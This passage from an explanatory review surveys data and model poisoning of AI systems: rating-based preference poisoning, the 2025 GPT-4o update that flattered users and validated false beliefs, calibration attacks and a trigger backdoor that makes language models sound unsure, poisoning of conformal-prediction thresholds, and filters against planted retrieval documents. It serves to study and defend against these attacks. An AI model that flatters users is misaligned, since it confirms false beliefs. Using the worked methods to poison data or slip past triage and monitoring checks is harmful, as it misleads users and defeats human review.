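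The effect of dose was less consistent than those figures suggest. With about 15,000 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.6. With 200 poisoned examples, it scored only 2.4, while the smaller model scored 66.1. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but this last comparison strongly suggests the opposite. The uneven results make it risky to draw any rule about size or dose from the study.

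### Ratings skewed ChatGPT without an attacker

User ratings helped to skew ChatGPT when hundreds of millions of people were using it, though nobody had attacked it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

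According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Ratings can favour agreeable replies, so they probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI also lists fresher data and changes to memory as possible contributors. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

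OpenAI's checks before release had mostly looked good. None tested specifically for sycophancy, and a small trial with real users suggested that they liked the new version. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so OpenAI was partly testing the update with the same kind of signal that had skewed it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

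The incident is good evidence that ratings can affect a deployed commercial model, which the experiments on 7-billion-parameter models can't show. It provides little evidence of what a lone attacker could do, because the ratings came from many people who shared a mild preference for agreement, and they changed the model's general manner without planting a particular claim. Still, an assistant that validates whatever users believe will confirm some of their false beliefs, including a mistaken fear of medicine B.

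### Does pooling ratings protect a model?

Developers can reply that one person's ratings are a negligible share of the total. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If only one in a thousand of them rated a reply each week, an attacker's 200 ratings would be 0.04% of that week's total.

Pooling works well against an attacker when many other people rate the same subject, but less well when few do. Suppose a company collects a million ratings, of which 50 concern medicine B and the liver, and an attacker adds 200 more on that subject. Those 200 are about 0.02% of all ratings but 80% of the ratings on the subject. The 50 honest users may not counter the attack much either, because people who ask whether a medicine is safe often can't tell that the answer is wrong.

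Hillel and colleagues tested dilution with the false financial news. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false statement 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues also found for triggers in training text. Hillel and colleagues explain this by noting that ordinary feedback is mostly about other things, so it doesn't counteract the planted claim.

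This test used multiple choice, where the attack is strongest, and its lowest share of poison was 25 times the 0.04% in the ChatGPT example. It also didn't include honest users who rated answers to the same financial question, and pooling would have to rely on their ratings.

Theoretical work seems to conflict with this finding. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that the number of new preference pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. The two findings may be compatible, because the proof concerns an attacker who wants to bring the model's whole behaviour close to a chosen target. A larger dataset will usually contain more honest comparisons that oppose such a broad change. If the attacker wants to teach only one obscure claim, there may be hardly any comparisons that oppose it, however large the dataset becomes.

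Developers can also give ratings less weight. OpenAI combines user feedback with signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, so a planted falsehood would have to get past the signal for correctness. This makes it harder to plant a claim that graders can check, but does less to prevent a slight preference between two acceptable medicines. Without a published figure for how much each rating counts, outsiders can't work out how many ratings an attacker would need.

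Filtering should help most against the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, because few genuine users repeatedly ask a model to pick at random between two statements and keep upvoting the same one. It would probably help less against a dishonest supplier. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their planted replies closely resembled the originals in wording and meaning, which leaves a filter little to detect. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) instead changes the training method so that it can tolerate a limited number of reversed labels without having to find them first.

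## Can an attacker change how sure a model sounds without changing its answers?

Yes, researchers have done this with at least some kinds of system. They have done it with image classifiers, by altering the images, and with language models that answer multiple-choice questions, by altering the model. Attacks on the confidence that a chatbot states in words usually change some of its answers too. Planted documents also usually change some answers, and the false answers they produce tend to sound at least as sure as true ones.

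An accuracy test only compares the chosen answers with the correct ones, so it gives the same score before and after an attack that changes only the model's confidence. But people use confidence to decide what to check. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) cites studies in which users relied more on an AI system when it reported high confidence, and another in which a few confidently wrong answers were enough to damage users' trust and performance.

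Software uses confidence in the same way. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. On a set of trivia questions, its small Qwen model was right 54% of the time from memory and 73% with documents. An attacker who inflated the model's confidence would make the system skip the lookup and push its accuracy towards 54%.

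### What happens to an 80% rule

Suppose a company's assistant answers 1,000 questions about medicines, and a rule sends every answer below 80% confidence to a pharmacist. The assistant starts out perfectly calibrated:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Where they go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 760 | 40 | Straight to the user |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 | To the pharmacist |

The pharmacist corrects 80 errors, and the other 40 reach users. If an attacker raises the confidence of every answer to 99% without changing the answers, the pharmacist sees none of them, and all 120 errors reach users, three times as many as before. The model's accuracy is 88% in both cases.

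Obadinma and colleagues define four forms of calibration attack. The next table shows how each one would change the same 1,000 answers if the attack worked perfectly. Each question has four possible answers, and the pharmacist has time for 200 checks, picked at random from the flagged answers.

| Attack | Effect on confidence | Answers flagged | Errors that reach users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 200 | 40 |
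| Underconfidence | Lowers it on every answer | 1,000 | 96 |
| Overconfidence | Raises it on every answer | 0 | 120 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lowers it on right answers, raises it on wrong ones | 880 | 120 |
| Random confidence | Moves it to a random level | about 733 | 96 |

Lowering the model's confidence also does harm, because the pharmacist spends most of the day checking correct answers. With unlimited time, the pharmacist would catch every error under the underconfidence attack but none under maximum miscalibration.

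### Small changes to images

Obadinma and colleagues tested the four attacks on image classifiers, which assign each picture a label and a probability. Their program makes a small change to an image's pixels. It keeps the change if the confidence moves the right way and the label stays the same, then tries again. If $p_k$ is the probability of the chosen label $k$, the overconfidence attack minimises

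$$1 - p_k$$

and the underconfidence attack minimises the lead over the runner-up:

$$p_k - \max_{j \neq k} p_j$$

The other two attacks combine these. One version of the program needs only the model's outputs, and another uses its internal workings.

The researchers attacked two types of classifier, ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), on three collections of images: CIFAR-100 (small photos in 100 classes), Caltech-101 (photos of objects) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). These are the results for the version that sees only outputs, measured by ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

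| Model and images | Accuracy | ECE before | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
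| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 94.7% | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

Three of the attacks made calibration many times worse in most cases. The overconfidence attack looks mild by comparison, and in four of the six rows it lowered the ECE. For example, the ViT on CIFAR-100 was right 93.5% of the time but reported an average confidence of 88.2%. The attack raised its average confidence to 97.4%, which is slightly closer to its accuracy. A company that watched only ECE would conclude that calibration had improved, even though a rule that flags answers below 80% confidence would now catch far fewer of the model's mistakes.

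Overconfidence is easier to see in a less accurate model. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Emde, Pinto and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's confidence on ImageNet, a harder dataset, which increased its calibration error from 3.7% to 23.7%. A model that was nearly always certain but wrong about a quarter of the time would have about the same calibration error.

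Lowering confidence is also easier than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images that started at about 90% confidence, the ResNet attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by 10 points and 36.5 to raise it by 10.

Detectors that look for altered images did worse against calibration attacks than against ordinary attacks, which change the predicted label. On CIFAR-100, the detector SpectralDefense perfectly separated altered from unaltered images under ordinary attacks. It scored 70.5 against the underconfidence attack and 52.3 against the overconfidence attack, on a scale where 50 is guessing. But it scored 94.2 against a version of the overconfidence attack that used the model's internals, so these changes aren't always hard to detect.

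The best defence overall was the researchers' own, which moves low confidence scores into a higher range. Under maximum miscalibration, it held the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 0.218, compared with 0.643 for temperature scaling, a standard way to correct confidence. A lower ECE may not help the pharmacist, though, because raising low scores could also lift doubtful answers over the 80% threshold.

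None of this is data poisoning, because the attacker has to alter each image before it reaches the classifier, and the model stays the same. The 2024 study credits Galil and El-Yaniv with identifying attacks on confidence in 2021. It also describes a 2023 attack that did poison training data, to make a classifier highly confident about chosen inputs outside the subject it was built to classify.

### A backdoor that changes only confidence

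Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, built the attack into four language models (Qwen2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 34B) by fine-tuning them on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a trigger. The trigger was a short string of text, a change from "Answer:" to "The answer is", or instructions rewritten in a Shakespearean style.

Training minimised a loss with two parts:

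$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, P) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$$

The first part applies to questions with the trigger and measures how far the model's probabilities $P$ are from $U$, which gives every option the same probability. The second part rewards the model for keeping its original answer, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose a model gives its chosen option 95% and each of the other five 1%. With the trigger, it might still choose that option but give it only 18% and the others 16.4% each, so that it appears to be guessing.

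The researchers also tested the models on a fifth dataset, about summarising documents. The text trigger raised uncertainty on 100% of questions for three models and 97.2% for Yi. They counted any rise, however small, so these rates show how consistent the effect is but not how large. They checked the answers by comparing overall accuracy with and without the trigger, which could miss changes if some answers became right while others became wrong.

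The backdoor carried over well to other questions in three of the models. The exception was Mistral, whose uncertainty rose on 57.2% of questions from a US medical licensing exam. This is weak evidence of any effect, since random variation alone could raise a model's uncertainty on about half of the questions.

Simple repairs mostly failed to stop the trigger from working. After further tuning on 2,000 clean questions, it still worked on Mistral 100% of the time. Deleting suspicious words from the prompt left its success rate at 98%, and removing a fifth of the model's parameters left it at 76.8%.

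This attack needs more access than most poisoning because it adds a new term to the loss, which someone who only contributes examples can't do. It therefore counts as model poisoning, not data poisoning. The attack only lowers confidence. For example, a rival of medicine B's maker could use B's brand name as a trigger, so that an assistant gives the right answer about B but appears to doubt it. The same method might raise confidence if the target put nearly all the probability on one option, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test this. They also acknowledge that uncertainty is much harder to define and measure in free text than in multiple choice.

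### Confidence stated in words

Chatbot users rarely see probabilities, but they can ask the model how sure it is. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the confidence figure that a model writes out. Their programs replaced words in the user's question with synonyms, added typos, or swapped and deleted words, searching for changes that reduced this figure. The questions covered medicine, common misconceptions and general reasoning.

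| Attack on the question | Average fall in confidence | Questions where it fell | Right answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 | 5.8 points | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Random word changes, same models | 7.6 points | 42.5% | 42.0% |
| Random word changes, Llama 3 70B | 4.7 points | 32.5% | 26.6% |
| Random word changes, GPT-4o | 4.8 points | 37.9% | 13.3% |

The average falls are small because confidence didn't fall on most questions. Where the synonym attack succeeded, confidence fell by 18.5 points on average, enough to take an answer from 95% to below the pharmacist's threshold. But the attack also changed more than a fifth of the right answers, so an accuracy test could well reveal it.

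An attacker who can add text to the developer's standing instructions can affect every user at once. Obadinma and Zhu searched for a string of words that would lower a model's confidence on any question when added to those instructions. In the most extreme case, the average confidence of Llama 3 8B fell by 29.5 points, and all of its correct answers changed. Much of the change in answers was unrelated to confidence, since random words in the same place changed 82% of the correct answers while lowering confidence by only 1.3 points.

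All of these attacks lower confidence. Another of their tests, more relevant to overconfidence, used sentences that other researchers had altered to make models misjudge the sentences' tone. Stated confidence fell by at most 5%. They interpret this as robustness, but it is a weakness for a triage rule, because the model makes more mistakes at nearly the same confidence and the rule catches few of the new ones.

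### Do planted documents make false answers sound surer?

Three studies from 2026 suggest that a model's confidence gives little warning of a planted document. In all three, the documents also change the model's answers, so an accuracy test on the affected questions would reveal the damage. The studies measure confidence in different ways and get different results.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, measured the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to its own words. The model read five documents for each question, and in the attacked version two of them were PoisonedRAG passages. With the planted passages, its average word probability was higher and its answers varied less over ten attempts. Ren and colleagues call this "blind confidence" and conclude that a detector that looks for hesitation won't find the attack.

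They attribute the rise in confidence to the way attackers write such passages, but it may occur simply because a PoisonedRAG passage states its answer outright. The test questions otherwise require the model to combine facts from several documents. A genuine passage that stated the true answer just as plainly might raise confidence as much, but the experiment didn't test this.

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) measured how definitive models' answers sounded. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions about common misconceptions, each with three passages, and Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definitive). The analysis covered questions that the models could answer correctly without passages. When all three passages were false, wrong answers scored about 1.6 points higher than wrong answers given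 with genuine passages. When one of the three was false, the increase was 1.2 points for GPT-4o and 0.9 for Llama.

Those differences are huge on a two-point scale, probably in part because the baseline was low. A rise of 1.6 is possible only if wrong answers with genuine passages averaged 0.4 or less, so most of them were hedged. The study also counted an answer as wrong if it merely failed to give the correct fact, so it may have compared "the passages don't say" with a plain false statement. A model told to sound confident wrote the false passages, and the two models may have copied that tone.

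When models state their confidence as a number, it seems to stay about the same even if they are given contradictory passages. *NOVA* (2026) gave two 8-billion-parameter models a correct passage, either alone or with passages that contradicted it. Average stated confidence was similar in both conditions, but calibration was much worse with the contradictions. For example, if a model states 85% confidence and is right 85% of the time, false passages that cut its accuracy to 55% would make it 30 points overconfident without changing its stated confidence. Even irrelevant passages made calibration worse in the study.

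The pharmacist's rule would fail whether the planted page raised the model's confidence or just didn't lower it, because a false answer about medicine B at 90% confidence goes straight to the user. All three studies used small or older models, so a current assistant might express more doubt when its sources disagree.

### What can a certificate guarantee?

Emde and colleagues' strongest attack raised an ImageNet model's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing any of its predicted labels. They also developed certificates for the calibration of image classifiers. A certificate is a mathematical limit on how much damage an attacker can do with changes up to a stated size.

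Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image and combines the model's predictions for all of them. This yields a radius, which is the size of change below which no attacker can alter the label, together with a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ on the confidence. The worst case for calibration is then easy to describe: every right answer drops to its lower limit and every wrong answer rises to its upper limit. For the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the exact bound over $N$ answers is

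$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\right)$$

Suppose a model gives one right answer at 90% confidence and one wrong answer at 60%, and no attack within the radius can lower the first below 80% or raise the second above 75%. Without an attack, the Brier score is (0.01 + 0.36)/2, or 0.185. No attack within the radius can raise it above (0.04 + 0.5625)/2, or about 0.30.

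ECE is harder to bound because a change in confidence can move an answer from one group to another. Emde and colleagues use a program to search for the worst arrangement, but the search may miss it, so their figure for ECE is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

The cost is high. The system has to classify 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and the guarantees weaken quickly as the permitted change grows. These are results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of answers that are right and that no attack within the radius can change:

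| Radius | Certified accuracy | Estimated worst-case ECE, standard robust training | Same, best new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The new training method fine-tunes the model on images altered to damage its calibration, and it helps most at the larger radii. But a worst-case error of 47% is still too large to be of much practical use. A radius of 1 is also a small change, equivalent to shifting each colour value in one of these images by about 5 steps out of 255 when spread evenly.

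Such certificates don't cover the attacks on language models, because they assume a fixed model and a slightly altered image. A planted document adds whole sentences to what the model reads, and a backdoor changes the model itself. The calculation also relies on correctly labeled test images, so someone who can change those labels can make the certificate wrong.

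## What happens when the data that sets a confidence threshold is poisoned?

Poisoned calibration data moves the threshold that decides which answers a system shows, withholds or sends to a person. The model and its accuracy don't change. In a calibration set of 99 examples, replacing five well-chosen examples lowers a guaranteed rate of 90% to 85%, and replacing ten can make the output useless. A larger set requires proportionally more replacements for the same effect.

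### How split conformal prediction sets a threshold

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and promises that the set will contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. That share is called the coverage. Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, describe split conformal prediction, which uses a trained model and a separate calibration set:

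1. Score each calibration example by how badly the model fits its true label. A simple score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label.
2. Sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest. For a target of $1-\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up.
3. For a new question, score every possible answer in the same way and output all those at or below the threshold.

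Suppose the threshold is 0.80, and a model gives "A is safer" 70%, "B is safer" 25% and "no difference" 5%. The scores are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95, so the set contains the first two answers. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) tested a rule under which a system acts alone if the set has one answer and asks a person if it has more. Under that rule, this question goes to the pharmacist. With a threshold of 0.60, the set would contain only "A is safer", and the answer would go straight to the user. With a threshold of 1, the set would always contain all three answers, so every question would go to the pharmacist.

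The guarantee for a new question $X$ with true answer $Y$ and output set $C(X)$ is

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The coverage guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is, provided that the calibration examples and the new question are exchangeable. This means that every ordering of them is equally likely, as if all were drawn from one pool. Planted examples don't come from that pool, so they break the condition. Like ECE, coverage is an average, so it can be high overall but much lower on medicine B.

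### A worked example with 99 scores

With 99 examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × 100 = 90. If no scores are tied, the true answer to a new question is equally likely to score in any of the 100 gaps around the 99 clean scores. It therefore falls at or below the 90th with probability 90/100. The same count gives the expected coverage after an attack:

| What the attacker does | New threshold | Expected coverage |
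|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Clean 90th score | 90% |
| Replaces 5 examples above the threshold with very low scores | Clean 85th score | 85% |
| Replaces the 5 lowest with very high scores | Clean 95th score | 95% |
| Replaces the 10 lowest with the highest possible score | A planted score | 100%, because every label is always included |

In the second row, five planted scores take the bottom positions, so the clean 85th score moves up to 90th place. In the last row, only 89 genuine scores remain, and a planted score is in 90th place.

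An attacker can raise or lower these scores by changing only the labels. Putting a wrong label on an easy question produces a high score. Relabelling a model's confident wrong answer as correct turns a high score into a low one, and a careless labeller who accepts all the model's answers would do the same by accident.

To lower coverage much, an attacker has to choose carefully which examples to replace. If the attacker replaces five at random with very low scores, the threshold is the 85th of the 94 genuine scores left, and expected coverage is 85/95, or 89.5%. Replacing five at random with very high scores raises expected coverage to 90/95, or 94.7%, almost as much as when the attacker chooses which five to replace. Raising coverage is easier when the target is stricter. With 999 examples and a 99% target, replacing the ten lowest scores with very high ones is enough to include every label,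 which takes 1% of the set, compared with 10% for a 90% target.

Adding clean examples dilutes this kind of poison, unlike the triggers that Souly and colleagues planted in training text. But if a company sets a separate threshold for each subject, so that a good average doesn't hide poor results on one of them, each calibration set is smaller. If 99 examples set the threshold for medicine B, replacing five of them is again enough to shift it noticeably.

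### When several organisations share the calibration

Hospitals can calibrate a shared model without exchanging patient data if each one sends only a summary of its scores. A dishonest hospital can then invent its summary without having to find or relabel any examples.

Kang and colleagues simulated this on five datasets, including sleep recordings and pathology images, with 40% of the contributors malicious and a coverage target of 90%. When the planted scores lowered the threshold, coverage fell to between 80.5% and 83.7%, close to the expected 83%. Genuine scores made up about 60% of the pool, so the threshold should have covered (0.9 − 0.4)/0.6 of them. When the planted scores raised the threshold, every prediction set contained every label, including all 200 labels on one dataset.

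The defence compares the contributors' summaries and excludes those furthest from the rest. It restored coverage to 89.2–90.4% under both attacks, but it relies on most contributors being honest.

In a newer simulation with synthetic data, Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026), in *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction*, had 20 of 100 contributors corrupt both the training and the calibration of a model that predicts a numerical range instead of a set of labels. When these contributors planted high scores, coverage rose to about 93%, and the ranges were 2.2 times as wide as with the researchers' full defence. Excluding suspicious contributors only from calibration still left the ranges 1.8 times as wide, so most of the extra width came from the attack on training.

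These papers don't all score labels in the same direction. Some researchers score how *well* a label fits and keep labels at or above a low threshold, so an attacker who wants to reduce coverage has to raise the threshold. The papers also use "coverage attack" to mean different things. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the attack reduces coverage, but in Lari and colleagues' experiments and in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026), it makes the ranges too wide.

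Neither these papers nor the two on certified defences below report a real attack on a calibration set. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since a victim who checked the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong.

### Two defences with mathematical guarantees

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) considers an attacker who can change the labels of up to $k$ calibration examples, or alter their content by a limited amount. Because the defender doesn't know which examples were changed, the method considers every calibration set the attacker could have started from and uses the threshold that lets in the most labels. The original clean set is one of these, so the threshold is at least as inclusive as the clean one, and average coverage stays at or above the target. A standard optimisation program finds the threshold in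 a few minutes.

They tested label changes on the ten-class CIFAR-10 photos, with a target of 90%:

| Labels the attacker may change | Coverage under attack, no defence | Coverage under attack, with defence | Labels per set with defence, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

Protecting against one changed label made the prediction sets 12% larger, and protecting against two made them 15% larger, even when nobody attacks. The first changed label lowered coverage by 2.5 percentage points, which is more than expected. One change can move the threshold by only one position, which is worth about one percentage point with 100 to 150 calibration examples. The reason for the larger drop isn't clear.

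Protection against altered images can require much larger prediction sets. The sets averaged 1.84 labels when the attacker could slightly alter three calibration images and 3.17 when the attacker could alter all of them. Roughly doubling the permitted change raised the second average to 7.32 of the ten classes, which gives a user very little information. The defender also has to choose $k$ in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who changes more than $k$ examples or who adds or deletes any.

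*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) covers an attacker who can add, delete, alter and relabel examples in both the training and calibration data. Its defence sorts the calibration images into separate groups by the sum of their pixel values, so adding, deleting or relabelling an image affects only one group. Each group produces its own threshold and set of labels, and the final set contains the labels that appear in enough of the groups' sets.

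The main test split 1,000 CIFAR-10 images into 22 groups. At a 90% target, the paper's formula requires at least 18 groups to support a label. A label that all 22 groups support would therefore stay in the set if it lost four of them, but not five. With up to four poisoned examples, over 93% of the sets provably lost no label. Protection against extra labels was stronger, since over 87% of the sets provably gained none even with 15 poisoned examples.

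This protection hardly enlarged the sets, which averaged 0.94 labels. An average below 1 means that some sets were empty. Protecting the training data was far more expensive, because it required 100 classifiers, each trained on a separate part of the data:

| What the attacker can poison | Examples poisoned | Sets that provably lose no label | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration set | 4 | Over 93% | 0.94 |
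| Training data | 4 | Over 34% | 3.18 |
| Both | 3 in each | Over 31% | 3.41 |

A certified set contains every label it would have contained with clean data, but the right answer may have been missing from the start, so these percentages don't measure coverage. The usual coverage guarantee still applies only to clean data. By the counting argument, changing four labels in an undefended calibration set of 1,000 would lower average coverage by only about 0.4 points. The defence is therefore mainly useful for individual answers, because it can prove that one patient's result doesn't depend on a few bad examples. Zargarbashi and colleagues' method instead protects average coverage.

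### Conformal methods for language models

Hu and Su list conformal methods that let language models answer multiple-choice questions, check the factual accuracy of longer text, or decline to answer. All of them assume clean calibration data. According to *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), these methods typically build a set of answers or filter out low-confidence outputs. If the calibration labels record whether statements are true, a contractor who marks false statements about medicine B as true can loosen the filter and let more false statements reach users.

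The method in that paper uses each prompt's embedding to adjust its scores, so that coverage is more even across subjects. Its design suggests, though no test result shows, that this could also help an attacker target one subject, because poisoned examples about medicine B would mainly affect questions with similar embeddings. The certified defences also need more work here, since Zargarbashi, Scholten and their colleagues tested them on images and a graph dataset with fixed labels, not on generated text.

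Clean calibration data doesn't protect against attacks on what the model reads later. Hu and Su cut coverage from 90% to 74% with fake messages in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer. In *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026), injected content cut one model's accuracy from 95% to 37% while its average confidence stayed at 83%. Defenders can prepare for some of these attacks by altering the calibration examples. Qian and Xing found in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) that the strength of those alterations predictably controls coverage when an attacker later alters the inputs.

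### Temperature scaling and rules for abstaining

Many systems report one confidence figure instead of a set of answers. Developers often correct it with temperature scaling, which Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, calls the dominant way to calibrate a trained model. The system divides the model's raw score $z_k$ for each answer $k$ by a number $T$, the temperature, before converting the scores to probabilities:

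$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence in its chosen answer, and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Fitting $T$ means choosing the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood of the true labels, $-\sum_i \log p_{y_i}$, on a labelled set. This loss penalises low probabilities for the labelled answers, so false labels affect $T$ directly. Attackers can use the same procedure. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), an adversary fits a temperature to a badly miscalibrated model to make it easier to attack.

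Suppose a model chooses between two answers on 100 calibration questions, always with 90% confidence, and is right on 75. The best $T$ is 2, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1 and so lowers the confidence from 90% to the correct 75%. If an attacker relabels 15 of the 25 wrong answers as right, the model appears to be right on 90, so the best $T$ is 1 and the confidence stays at 90%. The rule that sends answers below 80% confidence to a pharmacist would send all of these answers if the labels were correct, but none with the poisoned labels.

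Accidental label errors can also distort the fit. In experiments, *Attended Temperature Scaling* (2018) found that even a few per cent of randomly wrong labels kept ordinary temperature scaling from finding the best $T$. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, reports that calibration is more susceptible to label noise than training is, and corrects for it with an estimate of how the errors arise. Deliberate errors needn't follow a pattern that can be estimated this way. When a model is accurate, random errors mostly affect answers it got right, which makes the system underconfident, whereas an attacker can mislabel only the wrong answers and make it overconfident.

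An insider may be able to steer individual decisions without false labels. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, studied nine credit-risk datasets and argues that someone could do this by choosing among standard calibration methods, while overall performance looked unchanged. Manipulating the choice of method isn't data poisoning, but a check of overall performance could miss either one.

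A rule for when to abstain has the same weakness if its threshold comes from labelled examples. Suppose a company lets its assistant answer only at confidence levels where at least 95% of the calibration answers were right. Of 100 calibration answers with 80 to 85% confidence, 80 were right, so the assistant should decline to answer at that level. If an attacker relabels 15 of the 20 wrong answers as right, the group appears to be 95% accurate. The assistant then starts answering questions at that level and gets one in five wrong.

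## How can planted documents be caught before they shape an answer?

Operators can catch many planted documents. In laboratory tests, the best defences cut the success rate of some attacks from over 60% to a few per cent. But each defence relies on a signal, such as a known author, unusual wording or disagreement between passages, and a careful attacker can often remove that signal. Operators can first control who may add documents, then filter what the retriever returns, then limit how far one passage can influence the answer. If a planted document gets past all of these, they can still trace it after someone complains.

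### Who may write, and where a document came from

The earliest defence uses a document's history rather than its wording, so it works even if a false page is fluent and plausible. A hospital, for example, can let only its pharmacists add pages to its guidelines, and can record who added each page and when. To plant a false page about medicine B, an attacker would need a pharmacist's account, and the record would show whose account was used.

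Only two of the 56 defence papers that Xu and colleagues classify deal mainly with what enters a collection and where it came from. D-RAG decentralises both access control and records of where documents came from. Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to tie each answer to the source of its evidence. By comparison, 19 papers are about secrecy, meaning who may read a collection and what information leaks through its answers.

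A record of origin shows who published a claim, not whether it is true. The hot-dog ranking, for example, did come from Germain's website. Such records also do little to stop an insider, and an operator knows nothing about most authors on the public web. The operator can give more weight to credible sources, as the RA-RAG method does, but an honest new clinic might then start with as little weight as a fake one.

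### Blocking pages that strangers can edit

Zhang and colleagues tested a crude form of source control on Co-STORM, one of the open-source research agents in their Cornell study. They blocked eight sites where users write the content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran the same 176 questions with and without the block. The block stops the attack they studied, because a comment planted on a blocked site can't reach the agent.

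According to the paper's abstract, blocking these sites makes the reports worse, but a grading model's average score for the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The agent didn't search more to compensate, so the average number of pages it retrieved fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and citations fell from 14.9 to 12.9.

Zhang and colleagues argue that such scores mostly reflect how well the model writes, and that their measure of source diversity doesn't fully capture how informal and first-hand user comments are. This is plausible, since someone trying to cancel a Comcast contract may learn more from another customer than from the company's help page. But the experiment doesn't show how much readers would lose without those comments. It also covered only one agent, and the effect could be larger for OmniThink, which retrieves fewer pages. A fixed list of blocked sites would miss false pages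 on an attacker's own website.

### Can a filter recognise planted text by its wording?

Some attacks on retrieval use gibberish strings that rank well. A filter can catch these by discarding text that is hard to predict (high perplexity). Zhang and colleagues tested three such detectors on 300 snippets with planted text and 300 genuine ones of similar length. They measured how often each detector would rank a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing would score 50%.

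The detectors scored just 62 to 68%, and only if low perplexity counted as suspicious. The planted text was more fluent than the genuine comments, so the usual filter, which removes high-perplexity text, would have discarded the wrong snippets. All three detectors used GPT-2 models, which are old and small, so a newer detector might do better.

A stronger language model could instead read each passage and judge whether it looks manipulated. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would add 7 to 11% to the agents' model calls if it covered only user-written pages, and 33 to 61% if it covered every page. They didn't measure how accurate the model's judgments would be.

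### TRIS and the repeated question

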